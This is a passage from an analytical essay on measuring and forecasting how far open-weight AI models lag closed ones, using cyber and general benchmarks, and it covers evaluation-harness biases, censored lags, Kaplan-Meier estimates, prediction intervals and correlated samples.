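GLM-5.3's results also show that two models can score equally on one test and very differently on another. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities in source code, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can turn vulnerabilities into working exploits. Z.ai published these results on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 / Fable 5 |
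|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 78.1% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit, tasks solved out of 869 | 130 | 39 | 120 | 247 |

The last column has two names because the sources disagree about which Anthropic model earned the scores. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attribute them to Mythos 5. Z.ai's heading is "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", and Axios also names Fable 5. The fallback is probably a weaker model that handles requests blocked by safeguards. If so, the scores may understate what the Anthropic model can do.

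GLM-5.3 had caught up with Fable 5 on CyberGym. Its lead of 0.7 points, or about 11 of the 1,507 tasks, is within the noise of a single run, so the two are best treated as tied. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and the weights of GLM-5.3 came out around 28 August, which makes the lag 2.6 months. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was still nearly 24 points behind, so the lag couldn't be measured yet. A forecaster who used CyberGym as a proxy for the ability to attack software would have announced a catch-up that hadn't happened. The lags for GLM-5.2 had already differed between AISI's short tasks and its simulated networks, though by a smaller margin.

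The split may arise because CyberGym no longer separates strong models well. All eight models in Z.ai's table score between 77% and 85% on it, whereas on ExploitBench they range from 24% to 78%. A less likely explanation is that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, as Axios reported. GLM-5.2 had the same profile before that training, scoring within a point of Opus 4.8 on CyberGym and almost 16 points behind on ExploitBench. The new training also helped more with exploitation than with finding vulnerabilities, as GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score is more than double GLM-5.2's.

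Outside evaluators support Z.ai's ExploitBench figures better than its CyberGym figure. On ExploitBench, Z.ai lists 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 24% and 32% for the same models. The CyberGym score appeared in Z.ai's announcement but not on the benchmark maintainers' leaderboard, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

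Even within ExploitBench, models with equal scores can differ in capability, because the benchmark gives partial credit. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the final stage, running arbitrary code, in any of 41 tasks. GPT-5.5 has reached that stage in set-ups that scored 29% and 33%. The comparison is rough because the harnesses differed, but a forecaster who cares about finished exploits should count those instead of using the average score.

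Counting finished exploits can also favour the open-weight model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 completed 50 exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview completed 56. Chance could easily produce a difference of six. By this count, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview when its weights came out, although it still trailed on the Cyber ECI in mid-October.

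Averages can also understate what a patient attacker could do with a model. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in ten attempts at AISI's 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. But it completed the whole attack once, which may be enough for an attacker who can try ten times and doesn't mind setting off alarms.

### When open-weight models look weaker than they are

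Some errors make open-weight models score too low, which makes the lag look too long and the forecast date too late. Most of these errors come from the harness, which is the software, tools and budget an evaluator uses to run a model.

The prompt alone can change a model's score. CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt when it ran GLM-5.2 on mathematics benchmarks, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, although the prompt only specified how to lay out the answer. A drop of this size matters a great deal near the top of a scale. If a score of 98.6% on a school mathematics test fell by five points, the odds of solving a problem would fall to about a fifth of their previous value. An evaluator who used a standard prompt might have judged GLM-5.2 equal to a much older closed model.

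Hosting can also lower an open-weight model's score. The developer of a closed model usually runs it for the evaluator, but anyone can host an open-weight model. Evaluators with private questions often avoid Chinese developers' own services because they don't want the questions stored there. They use outside hosts that promise not to keep the data, and some of those hosts introduce bugs that slightly degrade the model. This mostly affects private benchmarks, so some of the difference between the public and private lags may come from hosting bugs instead of contamination.

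CAISI avoids hosting problems by downloading a model's weights and running them on rented servers with the developer's recommended settings. It then checks that it can reproduce some of the developer's published scores. For V4 Pro, it reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond and still measured an eight-month lag, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain that lag.

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the hosting arrangement limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

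How fast a host runs a model can also affect its score. Z.ai's time limits on ExploitGym take into account each model's typical speed, which is 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. In two hours, GLM-5.3 could produce about 830,000 tokens and solved 105 tasks, while Kimi K3 could produce only 290,000 and solved 36. In six hours, Kimi K3 could produce about 860,000 tokens and solved 70 tasks, so giving the models roughly equal token budgets removes about half of its shortfall. An equal time limit makes sense if an attacker is racing a defender, but an equal token budget is fairer for measuring what a model can do at all.

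Mixing scores from different evaluators can make the forecast catch-up date too early or too late. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI gave Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%, while the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the test, gave them about 69% and 85%. CAISI notes that it takes the mean over tasks, which is not the official way of combining them, and other settings may have differed too. If a forecaster uses ARC Prize's scores for the closed models but CAISI's 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, V4 Pro's score will be about six points too low by comparison, for reasons unrelated to its capability. With thresholds every five points, V4 Pro can then miss a threshold it would otherwise have reached and be paired with an older closed model, which makes the date too late. The error reverses if the open-weight scores come from developers who tuned the harness and the closed scores come from an evaluator who didn't.

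Both scores should come from one evaluator that gives the models equal budgets and makes a reasonable effort to get the best out of each. The evaluator should also test the version of the closed model that the forecast is about. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for its capability tests, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. That is the right choice for establishing when a capability first appeared, but the resulting scores overstate how far ahead the closed models are for ordinary customers, who get the versions with safeguards.

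### Checking scores against real work

A surrogate is more trustworthy if models that score high on it can also do the real task. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 against actual browsers in an offline environment. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November 11 edition of *The Epoch Brief* that the model broke into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to get the same result on Chrome, without success, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

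The Firefox result is good evidence that GLM-5.3's exploitation scores reflect a real skill. It also supports Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), which considers whether such a small model's results can be real and suggests that the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its job. But the result shows only that the capability had spread by the time GLM-5.3's weights were public. To measure a lag, Epoch AI would have to run older closed models on the same browsers and find the earliest one that succeeds. The failure on Chrome is harder to interpret, since Epoch AI thinks that better prompting or a stronger model might change the outcome.

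AI models can also perform far worse on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares the time horizons that benchmarks imply with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the models handled tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the figure upward for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The estimates from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference comes from how task length is defined, because METR bases it on a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark estimates are three to four times as long as those from internal use.

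These figures come from inside two companies that build closed models, so we can't tell from them whether open-weight models fall short by more. If both groups fall short by the same factor at each score, the measured lag is still correct. But suppose a forecaster predicts when open-weight models will do a full day's research work by adding the lag to the date when a closed model's benchmark horizon reached eight hours. That start date is too early, because on Naam's figures no closed model could do such work reliably inside OpenAI or Google. The predicted catch-up date is therefore too early even if the lag is right.

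A benchmark lag understates the gap in capability if the same score comes to reflect less capability over time. Open-weight models reach each score later than closed ones, when developers have had longer to learn how to score well on the benchmark. An open-weight model that scores 80% in 2026 may therefore be less capable than a closed model that scored 80% in 2025. A forecaster can check for this by testing older and newer models with the same score on a fresh set of real tasks.

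### Who can run the weights

Even when an open-weight model matches a closed one, most people can't run it on their own computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01. Stored at one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the data-centre chips CAISI uses for its tests, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 H200s to hold the parameters. Storing each parameter in four bits reduces that to 10 H200s, or 44 top-end gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each, not counting the memory the model needs while it runs.

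GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and would fit on six H200s at one byte per parameter. A company or a well-funded criminal group can rent that many chips, but the model is too large for a laptop. In *GLM 5.2*, the developer okuvshynov found the similarly large GLM-5.2 much too slow to run locally and paid a hosting company instead. A user who depends on a host is partly in the same position as a closed model's customer, because the host can watch for misuse and close the account.

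A compressed version of a model is easier to run but may be weaker than the one that earned the benchmark score. The download page for *GLM-5.3* lists 37 compressed versions. CAISI found that storing GLM-5.2 at one byte per weight instead of two did not noticeably reduce its scores on two benchmarks, but stronger compression would need its own tests.

The release of the weights is a reasonable catch-up date for an attacker who can rent a server, but it is too early for people who have to use their own hardware. A forecast for them should use the release date of the first open-weight model that fits on their machines and, at the compression they would use, matches the closed model's score.

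## What about gaps that have not yet closed?

The lag for a threshold can be measured only once an open-weight model has crossed it. An average of past lags therefore leaves out every threshold that only closed models have crossed. Those thresholds include a disproportionate share of the long lags, so the average is too short and the forecast catch-up date is too early.

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of an average lag of 3.5 months left out gaps that had not yet closed, because it measured the distance between the closed and open-weight frontiers only at ECI levels that both had reached. The best open-weight model with a score was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, at 139.63. OpenAI's o3 had scored 144.16 and had been out for 6.5 months when Epoch AI published the estimate on 30 October. The average excluded that gap, which was already nearly twice as long as the average itself (assuming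 that Epoch AI's allowance for noise didn't cover the difference of 4.5 points). It also excluded the gap for GPT-5, which had scored 150 and had been out for almost three months.

When a gap has not yet closed, we know only that the lag is longer than the time observed so far. Statisticians call such lags right-censored. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate the incubation period, the time from infection to symptoms, early in an outbreak, because the people with the longest incubation periods haven't fallen ill yet. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, warn that leaving out unfinished cases makes the estimated delay too short. They cite an analysis of COVID-19 in early 2020 that put the mean incubation period at 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 days with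 one. The uncorrected estimate implied that a 10-day quarantine would cover 99% of cases, while the corrected one implied 14 days. In a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, the uncorrected mean can be too short by as much as half.

### Six thresholds, three of them unmatched

Suppose closed models have crossed six thresholds on a benchmark. Open-weight models crossed three of them 4, 5 and 6 months later. They have not yet crossed the other three, which closed models crossed 5, 7 and 9 months ago.

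The matched lags average 5 months, but the average for all six thresholds will be longer. Even if open-weight models crossed the other three today, the six lags would be 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 9 months, an average of 6. A forecast based on the matched lags is therefore at least a month too early, and this minimum doesn't depend on any statistical model.

In 1958, Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a better method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It estimates S(t), the probability that a lag is longer than t months. At each lag length where a match occurred, the forecaster counts the thresholds that were still unmatched and under observation just before it, finds the share that stayed unmatched, and multiplies the previous value of S(t) by that share.

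| Month | Thresholds still waiting | Matched | Share left unmatched | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.833 × 4/5 = 0.667 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.667 × 2/3 = 0.444 |

The number waiting falls from five to three between months 5 and 6, although only one threshold closed. The other has been unmatched for exactly 5 months. By convention it counts as waiting in month 5 and then drops out, because its later outcome is unknown. The median lag is the first month in which S(t) is 0.5 or lower, here month 6.

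Another approach is to assume that an unmatched threshold is equally likely to close in any month. The forecaster adds up all the waiting, finished or not, and divides by the number of matches:

(4 + 5 + 6 + 5 + 7 + 9) ÷ 3 = 36 ÷ 3 = 12 months

This is the mean lag under the constant-rate model. The median is 12 × ln 2, or 8.3 months.

If these invented lags applied to Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, the same six observations would give four different catch-up dates: 7 September 2026 using the mean of the matched lags, 7 October using the Kaplan-Meier median, mid-December using the constant-rate median, and 7 April 2027 using the constant-rate mean.

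Part of the difference comes from comparing a mean with a median. The constant-rate model allows for a few very long lags, which raise the mean well above the median. The model also assumes that a gap still open is as likely to close in the sixth month as in the first, but none of the gaps at the six thresholds closed before month 4. If the rate were constant, all six would last four months only about one time in seven.

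Developers need time to train a model, so some minimum delay is plausible. If no gap can close in the first four months and gaps close at a constant rate after that, the mean lag drops to 8 months and the median to 6.8. But the four-month minimum comes from the shortest of three observed lags, and the next lag could easily be shorter.

The Kaplan-Meier method assumes no particular shape for the distribution, but its estimate ends at month 9, the longest wait so far, when S(t) is still 0.444. The remaining thresholds could all be matched in month 10 or stay unmatched for years, so the method can't give a mean, only a lower bound of 6.8 months. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) tests prediction methods on 54 datasets with unfinished cases and excludes two others because they had no usable observations beyond some point in time. A constant-rate model does produce a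 number for the months after month 9, but that number comes from the model's assumption because there are no data for those months.

### How a constant lag can appear to shrink

Unfinished lags can also create a false trend. Suppose each lag is always equally likely to be 3, 6, 9 or 12 months, so the true mean stays at 7.5 months. A forecaster plots the completed lags by the date a closed model crossed each threshold.

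| When a closed model crossed the threshold | Lags that can have finished | Average of completed lags |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months ago | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 7.5 |
| 10 months ago | 3, 6, 9 | 6 |
| 7 months ago | 3, 6 | 4.5 |
| 4 months ago | 3 | 3 |

The lag seems to have fallen from 7.5 months to 3 because a threshold crossed four months ago can't yet have a measured lag of six months. If the forecaster extends this trend, the lag reaches zero for closed models released two months from now. Forecasts of when other models will match them would be 7.5 months too early on average.

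Estimates of hospital stays had the same problem during the pandemic. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains that a sample of completed stays contains too many short ones, because recently infected patients enter it only if they leave quickly. This bias is small for patients from early in the epidemic and larger for recent ones, so it matters most to analysts who want to know whether stays are changing over time. The same bias may explain part of the fall in lags from 440 days to 106 in Citizen Hacker's *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?*, where the trend stops at a score of 80%, short of the roughly 94% that Mythos Preview reached.

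A simple check is to compare the share of thresholds that open-weight models match within a fixed time after closed models cross them. In the invented example, open-weight models match a quarter of the thresholds within three months, whether closed models crossed them 13 months ago or 4. If that share stays level, there is no sign that the lag is shrinking. The forecaster can also plot each unmatched threshold by the time since closed models crossed it, so readers can see what the average leaves out.

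### Backward and forward lags

*How far behind are open models?*, the study that found longer lags on private benchmarks than on public ones, avoids the false trend by dating each lag to the open-weight release. It assigns the 4.3 months between o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 to January 2025, when R1 came out, instead of September 2024, when o1-preview did. This backward lag is counted from the open-weight release rather than from today, so it measures how old a gap was when it closed.

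Each gap is counted with the open-weight release that closes it, so leaving out gaps that are still open doesn't make the latest figure artificially short compared with earlier ones. In the invented example, if closed models cross thresholds at a steady pace, the open-weight models released in any month close equal numbers of 3-, 6-, 9- and 12-month gaps, so the backward average is always 7.5 months.

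When a new model closes gaps at several score thresholds, the study counts all of them, including the older gaps at lower thresholds. A reader asked online how the study would treat DeepSeek V4 Pro if it officially scored 40% on ARC-AGI-2. One of the researchers agreed that it would be paired with closed models about five months older at the higher thresholds and eight or nine months older at the lower ones. For the same reason, the study gives Kimi K2.5 a lag of ten months at one threshold, although the model as a whole was less than ten months behind.

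The chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives each open-weight model only one lag, which fairly describes where the model stands on its release day. But the chart leaves out the older gaps, so a forecaster who uses it to estimate how long a score typically stays unmatched will get too short an answer.

A forecaster usually needs the forward lag, which is how long open-weight models will take to reach today's closed frontier. *How far behind are open models?* acknowledges that this is often the more interesting question, but it can only measure the backward lag, which is how long ago closed models first matched today's best open-weight models. The two lags have the same average if closed models cross thresholds at a steady pace and the distribution of lags doesn't change.

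If the closed frontier speeds up, the backward lag becomes too short. Suppose lags are either 3 or 9 months, with equal probability. Closed models crossed two thresholds a month until six months ago and have crossed four a month since. Of the three gaps that close this month, two opened three months ago and one opened nine months ago, so the backward lag averages 5 months. The true average lag for the thresholds crossed in any given month is 6 months, so the forecast is a month too early. If the pace had halved instead of doubling, the backward lag would average 7 months and the forecast would be a month too late.

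Charniga and colleagues call this error dynamical bias. They recommend using forward delays and correcting for unfinished cases, because correcting a backward delay requires knowing how fast new cases were appearing. They advise against making both corrections at once because that makes the estimated delay too long.

In cyber tests, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months for the leading open-weight models of 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months in internal tests of earlier ones. AISI started from the open-weight models and looked back to earlier closed models, so leaving out unmatched closed models can't explain the narrowing. But defenders can't tell from this backward lag how long open-weight models will take to match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which were still unmatched.

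The forward lag can be much longer than the backward one if the leader stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through ideas that spread from the leader. The spread is faster when the gap is larger. If the leader halts, the spread slows as the follower gets closer, so catching up takes longer than the original lead by a factor of

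(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the follower's progress from the leader's ideas divided by its progress from its own research at the time of the halt. When u is 3.9, the factor is 2, and a six-month lead takes 12 months to close. The paper doesn't measure u. It works backwards from the AI Futures Project's proposed lead of 4 to 8 months and catch-up time of about 12. On those assumptions, a forecaster who used the six-month lead after a halt would be six months too early.

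### When part of the wait has already passed

A forecast for a threshold that is already unmatched should take the wait so far into account. If the threshold has waited w months, the probability that it will still be unmatched x months from now is

S(w + x) / S(w)

In the example with lags of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, a threshold still unmatched after seven months must have a lag of 9 or 12. Its expected lag is therefore 10.5 months, which leaves 3.5 months. A forecaster who subtracted the seven months from the original average of 7.5 would expect a match in two weeks, three months too early.

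On Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by 16 October 2026, 6.3 months after its announcement. With the same invented lags, the forecast made on the day of the announcement would have been about 22 November, 7.5 months later. By mid-October it should have moved to about 22 February 2027, because the gap had already outlasted the two shorter lags. Adding the full 7.5 months to 16 October would give the end of May, more than three months too late.

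Restarting the clock is correct only under the constant-rate model, in which the time already waited doesn't affect the time remaining. For the six thresholds in the earlier example, that model always predicts an average of 12 more months. It gives a gap still open after five months an 8% chance of closing in the next month, while the Kaplan-Meier estimate gives 33%, because S(t) falls from 0.667 to 0.444 between months 5 and 6.

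Neither figure is very reliable with so few matches. The Kaplan-Meier estimate also gives a zero chance of a match between months 7 and 9, because the one or two thresholds observed for that long happened not to be matched. A forecaster can reasonably smooth the curve there, but should explain how.

### Models that nobody has tested

A threshold can also look unmatched because nobody has tested the model that crossed it. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025, but Epoch AI had no ECI score for it when it published its October estimate. In the May 2026 edition, Epoch AI gives V3.2-Exp 145.19 and o3 147.27, which may be close enough to count as a match under its allowance for noise. If so, the gap to o3 closed after 5.5 months, although in October it seemed to be still open after 6.5.

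Epoch AI warned in October 2025 that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, and named gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2 as open-weight models it couldn't yet score. By May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had an ECI score of 140.79, well below o3. MiniMax-M2 still had no score, and neither did DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was a month old. Its missing score probably didn't matter much, since CAISI judged V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, and Kimi K2.6 already scored slightly above GPT-5 on the ECI.

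When tests are missing, the forecaster often knows only that a lag falls within some range, which is called interval censoring. Suppose a closed model crosses a threshold on 1 January. An open-weight model released on 1 April fails to reach it, nobody tests another released on 1 June, and a third, released on 1 September, passes. The lag is 5 months if the June model would have passed and 8 months if it wouldn't. Recording 8 months could make the forecast 3 months too late.

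The midpoint, 6.5 months, is certainly wrong, because no model came out in mid-July. Charniga and colleagues advise against using midpoints for this kind of data because they can bias the result. A better approach is to estimate how likely the June model was to pass, perhaps from its scores on similar tests, and use both possible lags in the calculation, each weighted by its probability.

Closed models missing from the records cause the opposite error. If an untested closed model would have crossed the threshold in November, the true lag is two months longer than the recorded lag, and a forecast based on the recorded lag is too early.

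*How far behind are open models?* rejects a threshold if testing a major untested model would probably have changed the threshold's lag significantly. For V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, for example, it says some thresholds might depend on whether anyone had run GLM-5.1, an earlier open-weight model.

This rule removes lags that are probably wrong, but it may also make the average too short. More open-weight models come out during a ten-month gap than during a three-month one, so it is more likely that an untested one would have crossed first. The rule is therefore likely to reject a larger share of long lags than of short ones. A forecaster can see how much this matters by putting the rejected lags back, first at their shortest plausible length and then at their longest, and recalculating the date each time.

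Sometimes a gap appears to stay open because testing has stopped. A reader of the study pointed out that METR had last evaluated a Chinese model in November 2025, when it tested a version of Kimi K2. If a closed model crossed a METR threshold in August 2025 and no open-weight model has been shown to match it, the forecaster knows only that the gap lasted at least three months. Counting up to the present assumes that models released since then would have failed the test, which makes the predicted catch-up date too late.

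### When the hardest thresholds are also the newest

All these corrections assume that the thresholds still open are like the ones that have already closed. The Kaplan-Meier method, for example, assumes that a threshold observed for only six months has the same chance of closing later as older thresholds had when they were six months old. If that assumption is wrong, the censoring is informative, because how long the forecaster has been able to observe a threshold is related to how long its lag will be.

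The method allows for longer lags at hard thresholds if the forecaster has watched some of those gaps long enough to see them close. But closed models usually cross the hardest thresholds last, so the forecaster has had the least time to observe the gaps that may take longest to close.

To see how well the corrections work, suppose that open-weight models always cross six easy thresholds 4 months after closed models do, and four hard ones 12 months after. The true mean lag is 7.2 months. Closed models crossed some of the ten thresholds 15 months ago and the rest 6 months ago.

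| Crossed 15 months ago | Crossed 6 months ago | Mean of completed lags | Kaplan-Meier mean | Constant-rate mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 easy, 2 hard | 3 easy, 2 hard | 6 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| 6 easy | 4 hard | 4 | None, because S(t) stops at 0.4 | 8 |

When both groups contain the same mix, the Kaplan-Meier method recovers the true mean exactly and the constant-rate model comes close. When all the hard thresholds are new, the Kaplan-Meier method gives a median of 4 months but no mean. The constant-rate mean of 8 months is close to the overall average only by luck. Hard thresholds take 12 months, so a forecast for one of them would be four months too early if it used the constant-rate mean and eight months too early if it used the mean of the completed lags.

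A forecast for Mythos Preview is closer to the case in the second row, since the model reached scores that no earlier model had. But if open-weight developers have become faster, they will close the gaps at the newest thresholds sooner than they closed the old ones, and a correction based on the old gaps will make the forecast date too late.

Charniga and colleagues recommend separate estimates for groups that are likely to have different delays, or a single model that includes the difference. Forecasters can do this by difficulty if some hard thresholds have already closed. In the second row, no hard thresholds have closed, so forecasters can't find the 12 months by reanalyzing the same lags.

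The forecaster can still show how much the forecast depends on the unmatched thresholds. In the example with matched lags of 4, 5 and 6 months, the mean is 6 months if all three unmatched thresholds are matched today. If their final lags are instead twice the time elapsed so far, at 10, 14 and 18 months, the mean rises to 9.5 months. These assumptions put the catch-up date for Mythos Preview at 7 October 2026 and about 22 January 2027. Only the first date is a firm limit, because the unmatched thresholds could take longer still.

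## How much can a handful of lags tell us?

Published lags are often based on very few open-weight models. AISI used two for its lag of 4 to 7 months, and Epoch AI used one, GLM-5.3, for its cyber lag of 6 to 7 months. Neither range is a margin of error, so forecasters can't use it to tell how much the next lag might differ from the last.

### The average lag and the next lag

Suppose a forecaster has measured five lags, of 3, 4, 4, 7 and 9 months. Their mean is 5.4 months and their standard deviation, which measures how widely they scatter, is 2.5. A confidence interval shows how precisely these lags pin down the long-run average. A prediction interval shows where the next single lag is likely to fall. For n lags with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the usual formulas are

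confidence interval = x̄ ± t × s × √(1/n)

prediction interval = x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier t accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from few data, and for five lags and a 95% interval it is 2.78. The confidence interval for the mean lag runs from 2.3 to 8.5 months, and the prediction interval for a single new lag runs from −2.2 to 13.0 months. A forecast for Claude Mythos Preview concerns one model, so it should use the prediction interval, which is almost two and a half times as wide.

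More data would help much less than one might hope, because individual lags would still differ from the average as much as before. With 100 lags of the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval for the average would shrink to between 4.9 and 5.9 months, but the prediction interval for a single lag would still run from 0.4 to 10.4 months.

The lower bound of −2.2 months can't be right, because it would mean that an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview around the end of January 2026, more than two months before Anthropic announced it. The formulas allow negative lags because they assume a normal distribution, which has no lower limit. For these five lags, the formulas give about a 6% chance of a negative lag.

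The forecaster can remove the problem by calculating the interval from the logarithms of the lags and converting the ends back to months. This method compares lags by their ratios, so 8 months is as far above 4 as 4 is above 2. The typical lag is then 5.0 months, and the 95% prediction interval runs from 1.3 to 19.7 months. For Mythos Preview, this puts the catch-up date between mid-May 2026 and late November 2027.

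Five lags can't show whether the logarithmic model is right either, and the upper end of the wider interval depends heavily on that model. An 80% interval depends on it less and is more useful for planning. It runs from 2.3 to 10.6 months, or from mid-June 2026 to late February 2027.

Prediction intervals are wide even for a fairly regular trend. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the ECI scores of 13 reasoning models, each the best in the world when it came out. The line gives a score of 160.1 for 23 April 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 157.2 to 164.8 for the next frontier model. That interval spans 7.6 points, or six and a half months of progress at 14 points a year.

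### One release can cross many thresholds

The formulas also assume that the lags are independent, so each one adds new information. Benchmark lags rarely are, because one strong open-weight release can cross many thresholds at once. The table below counts first crossings of every whole-number score from 127 to 152, using Epoch AI's ECI scores and release dates as of 1 September 2026. The count stops at 152 because Epoch dates Kimi K3, the next open-weight model to set a record, to its announcement, before Moonshot had published the weights.

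| Open-weight release | Thresholds it crossed first | Lags in months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 127, 128 | 3.4, 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 129 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Phi-4, December 2024 | 130, 131 | 5.7, 3.0 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 132, 133 | 3.4, 3.4 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 134 to 139 | 4.3 three times, 1.1 three times | 2.7 |
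| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 140, 141 | 5.3, 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 142 to 144 | 7.2, 3.8, 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 145, 146 | 6.7, 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 147, 148 | 9.4, 5.7 | 7.5 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 149, 150 | 8.0, 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 152 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The 26 lags come from only 12 releases by six developers. DeepSeek-R1 accounts for six of the lags, but these have only two distinct values. This is because R1 crossed all six thresholds on one day, while OpenAI had crossed the three lower ones on 12 September 2024 and the three higher ones on 17 December.

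A forecaster could get about 50 lags from the same releases by setting a threshold every half point, without learning anything new. Combining benchmarks can also mean counting the same evidence twice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight in the fit, although the questions haven't changed.

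The effective sample size is the number of independent lags that would pin down the average equally well. If n lags fall into groups of m, and r is the correlation between lags in the same group, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Suppose 20 crossings come from four main pairs of models, with five crossings each. If the same two models were first at every threshold in a group, the five lags would be identical and r would be 1. A value of 0.8 allows for a few thresholds where some other model got there first. The effective sample size is then

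20 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 20 ÷ 4.2 = 4.8

so the 20 crossings are worth about five independent lags.

With a standard deviation of 2.5 months, a forecaster who treated the 20 lags as independent would calculate a margin of error of 1.2 months either side of the average. The correct margin is about 3.6 months. The forecaster's standard error would be half the correct size, and it should also be multiplied by a larger number, because four groups give a poor estimate of how much groups differ.

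The value of r is hard to know, but the result doesn't depend on it much. The effective sample size is 6.7 if r is 0.5 and 4 if r is 1. Since r is the share of the lags' variance that comes from differences between groups, it is better to estimate it from the lags themselves than to borrow the median correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports between pairs of benchmarks. That correlation measures whether two benchmarks rank models in the same order, and Epoch AI warns that it tends to be higher when the models span many years, since almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one.

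### What should a bootstrap resample?

Analysts often measure uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from their data, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. They do this hundreds or thousands of times, and the spread of the results gives an uncertainty band.

The band is only right if the bootstrap draws independent units. *Bootstrapping for Evaluation* gives the example of a test set with several turns from each conversation. Drawing single turns makes the band too narrow, so the analyst should draw whole conversations. Similarly, a bootstrap of benchmark lags should draw each open-weight release together with all the thresholds it crossed.

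In the example with 20 crossings, resampling them individually would make the bootstrap band about half as wide as it should be. The comparison of public and private benchmarks, which used about 110 lags, put 90% bootstrap bands around its trend lines. If it resampled crossings individually, those bands are also too narrow. If its groups were like those in the example, its 110 lags would give only as much information as about 26 independent lags.

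Drawing whole releases still allows only 35 different combinations of four groups, and none contains a lag longer than the longest observed. Releases can also share a closed counterpart. The lags for three different open-weight models start with OpenAI's o1, so an error in o1's score affects all three.

A more thorough bootstrap resamples models from both groups and recalculates both frontiers each time. It would leave DeepSeek-R1 out of about 37% of its samples, which fairly shows how much the estimate depends on that release. But leaving models out can only delay either group's first crossings, so the resampled lags may be too long or too short on average. The forecaster should use their spread and keep the original estimate as the centre.

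### Lucky first crossings

Many first crossings are partly due to luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. It makes both groups appear to cross thresholds too early, so it distorts the lag between them only if it is larger for one group.

The size of the effect depends on how many models get a try, how noisy their scores are and how quickly the group improves:

months early = E(k) × noise ÷ progress per month

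Here k is the number of equally capable models tested, and E(k) is how far the best of k random scores lies above the average, in standard deviations. E(k) is 0.56 for two models and 1.16 for five.

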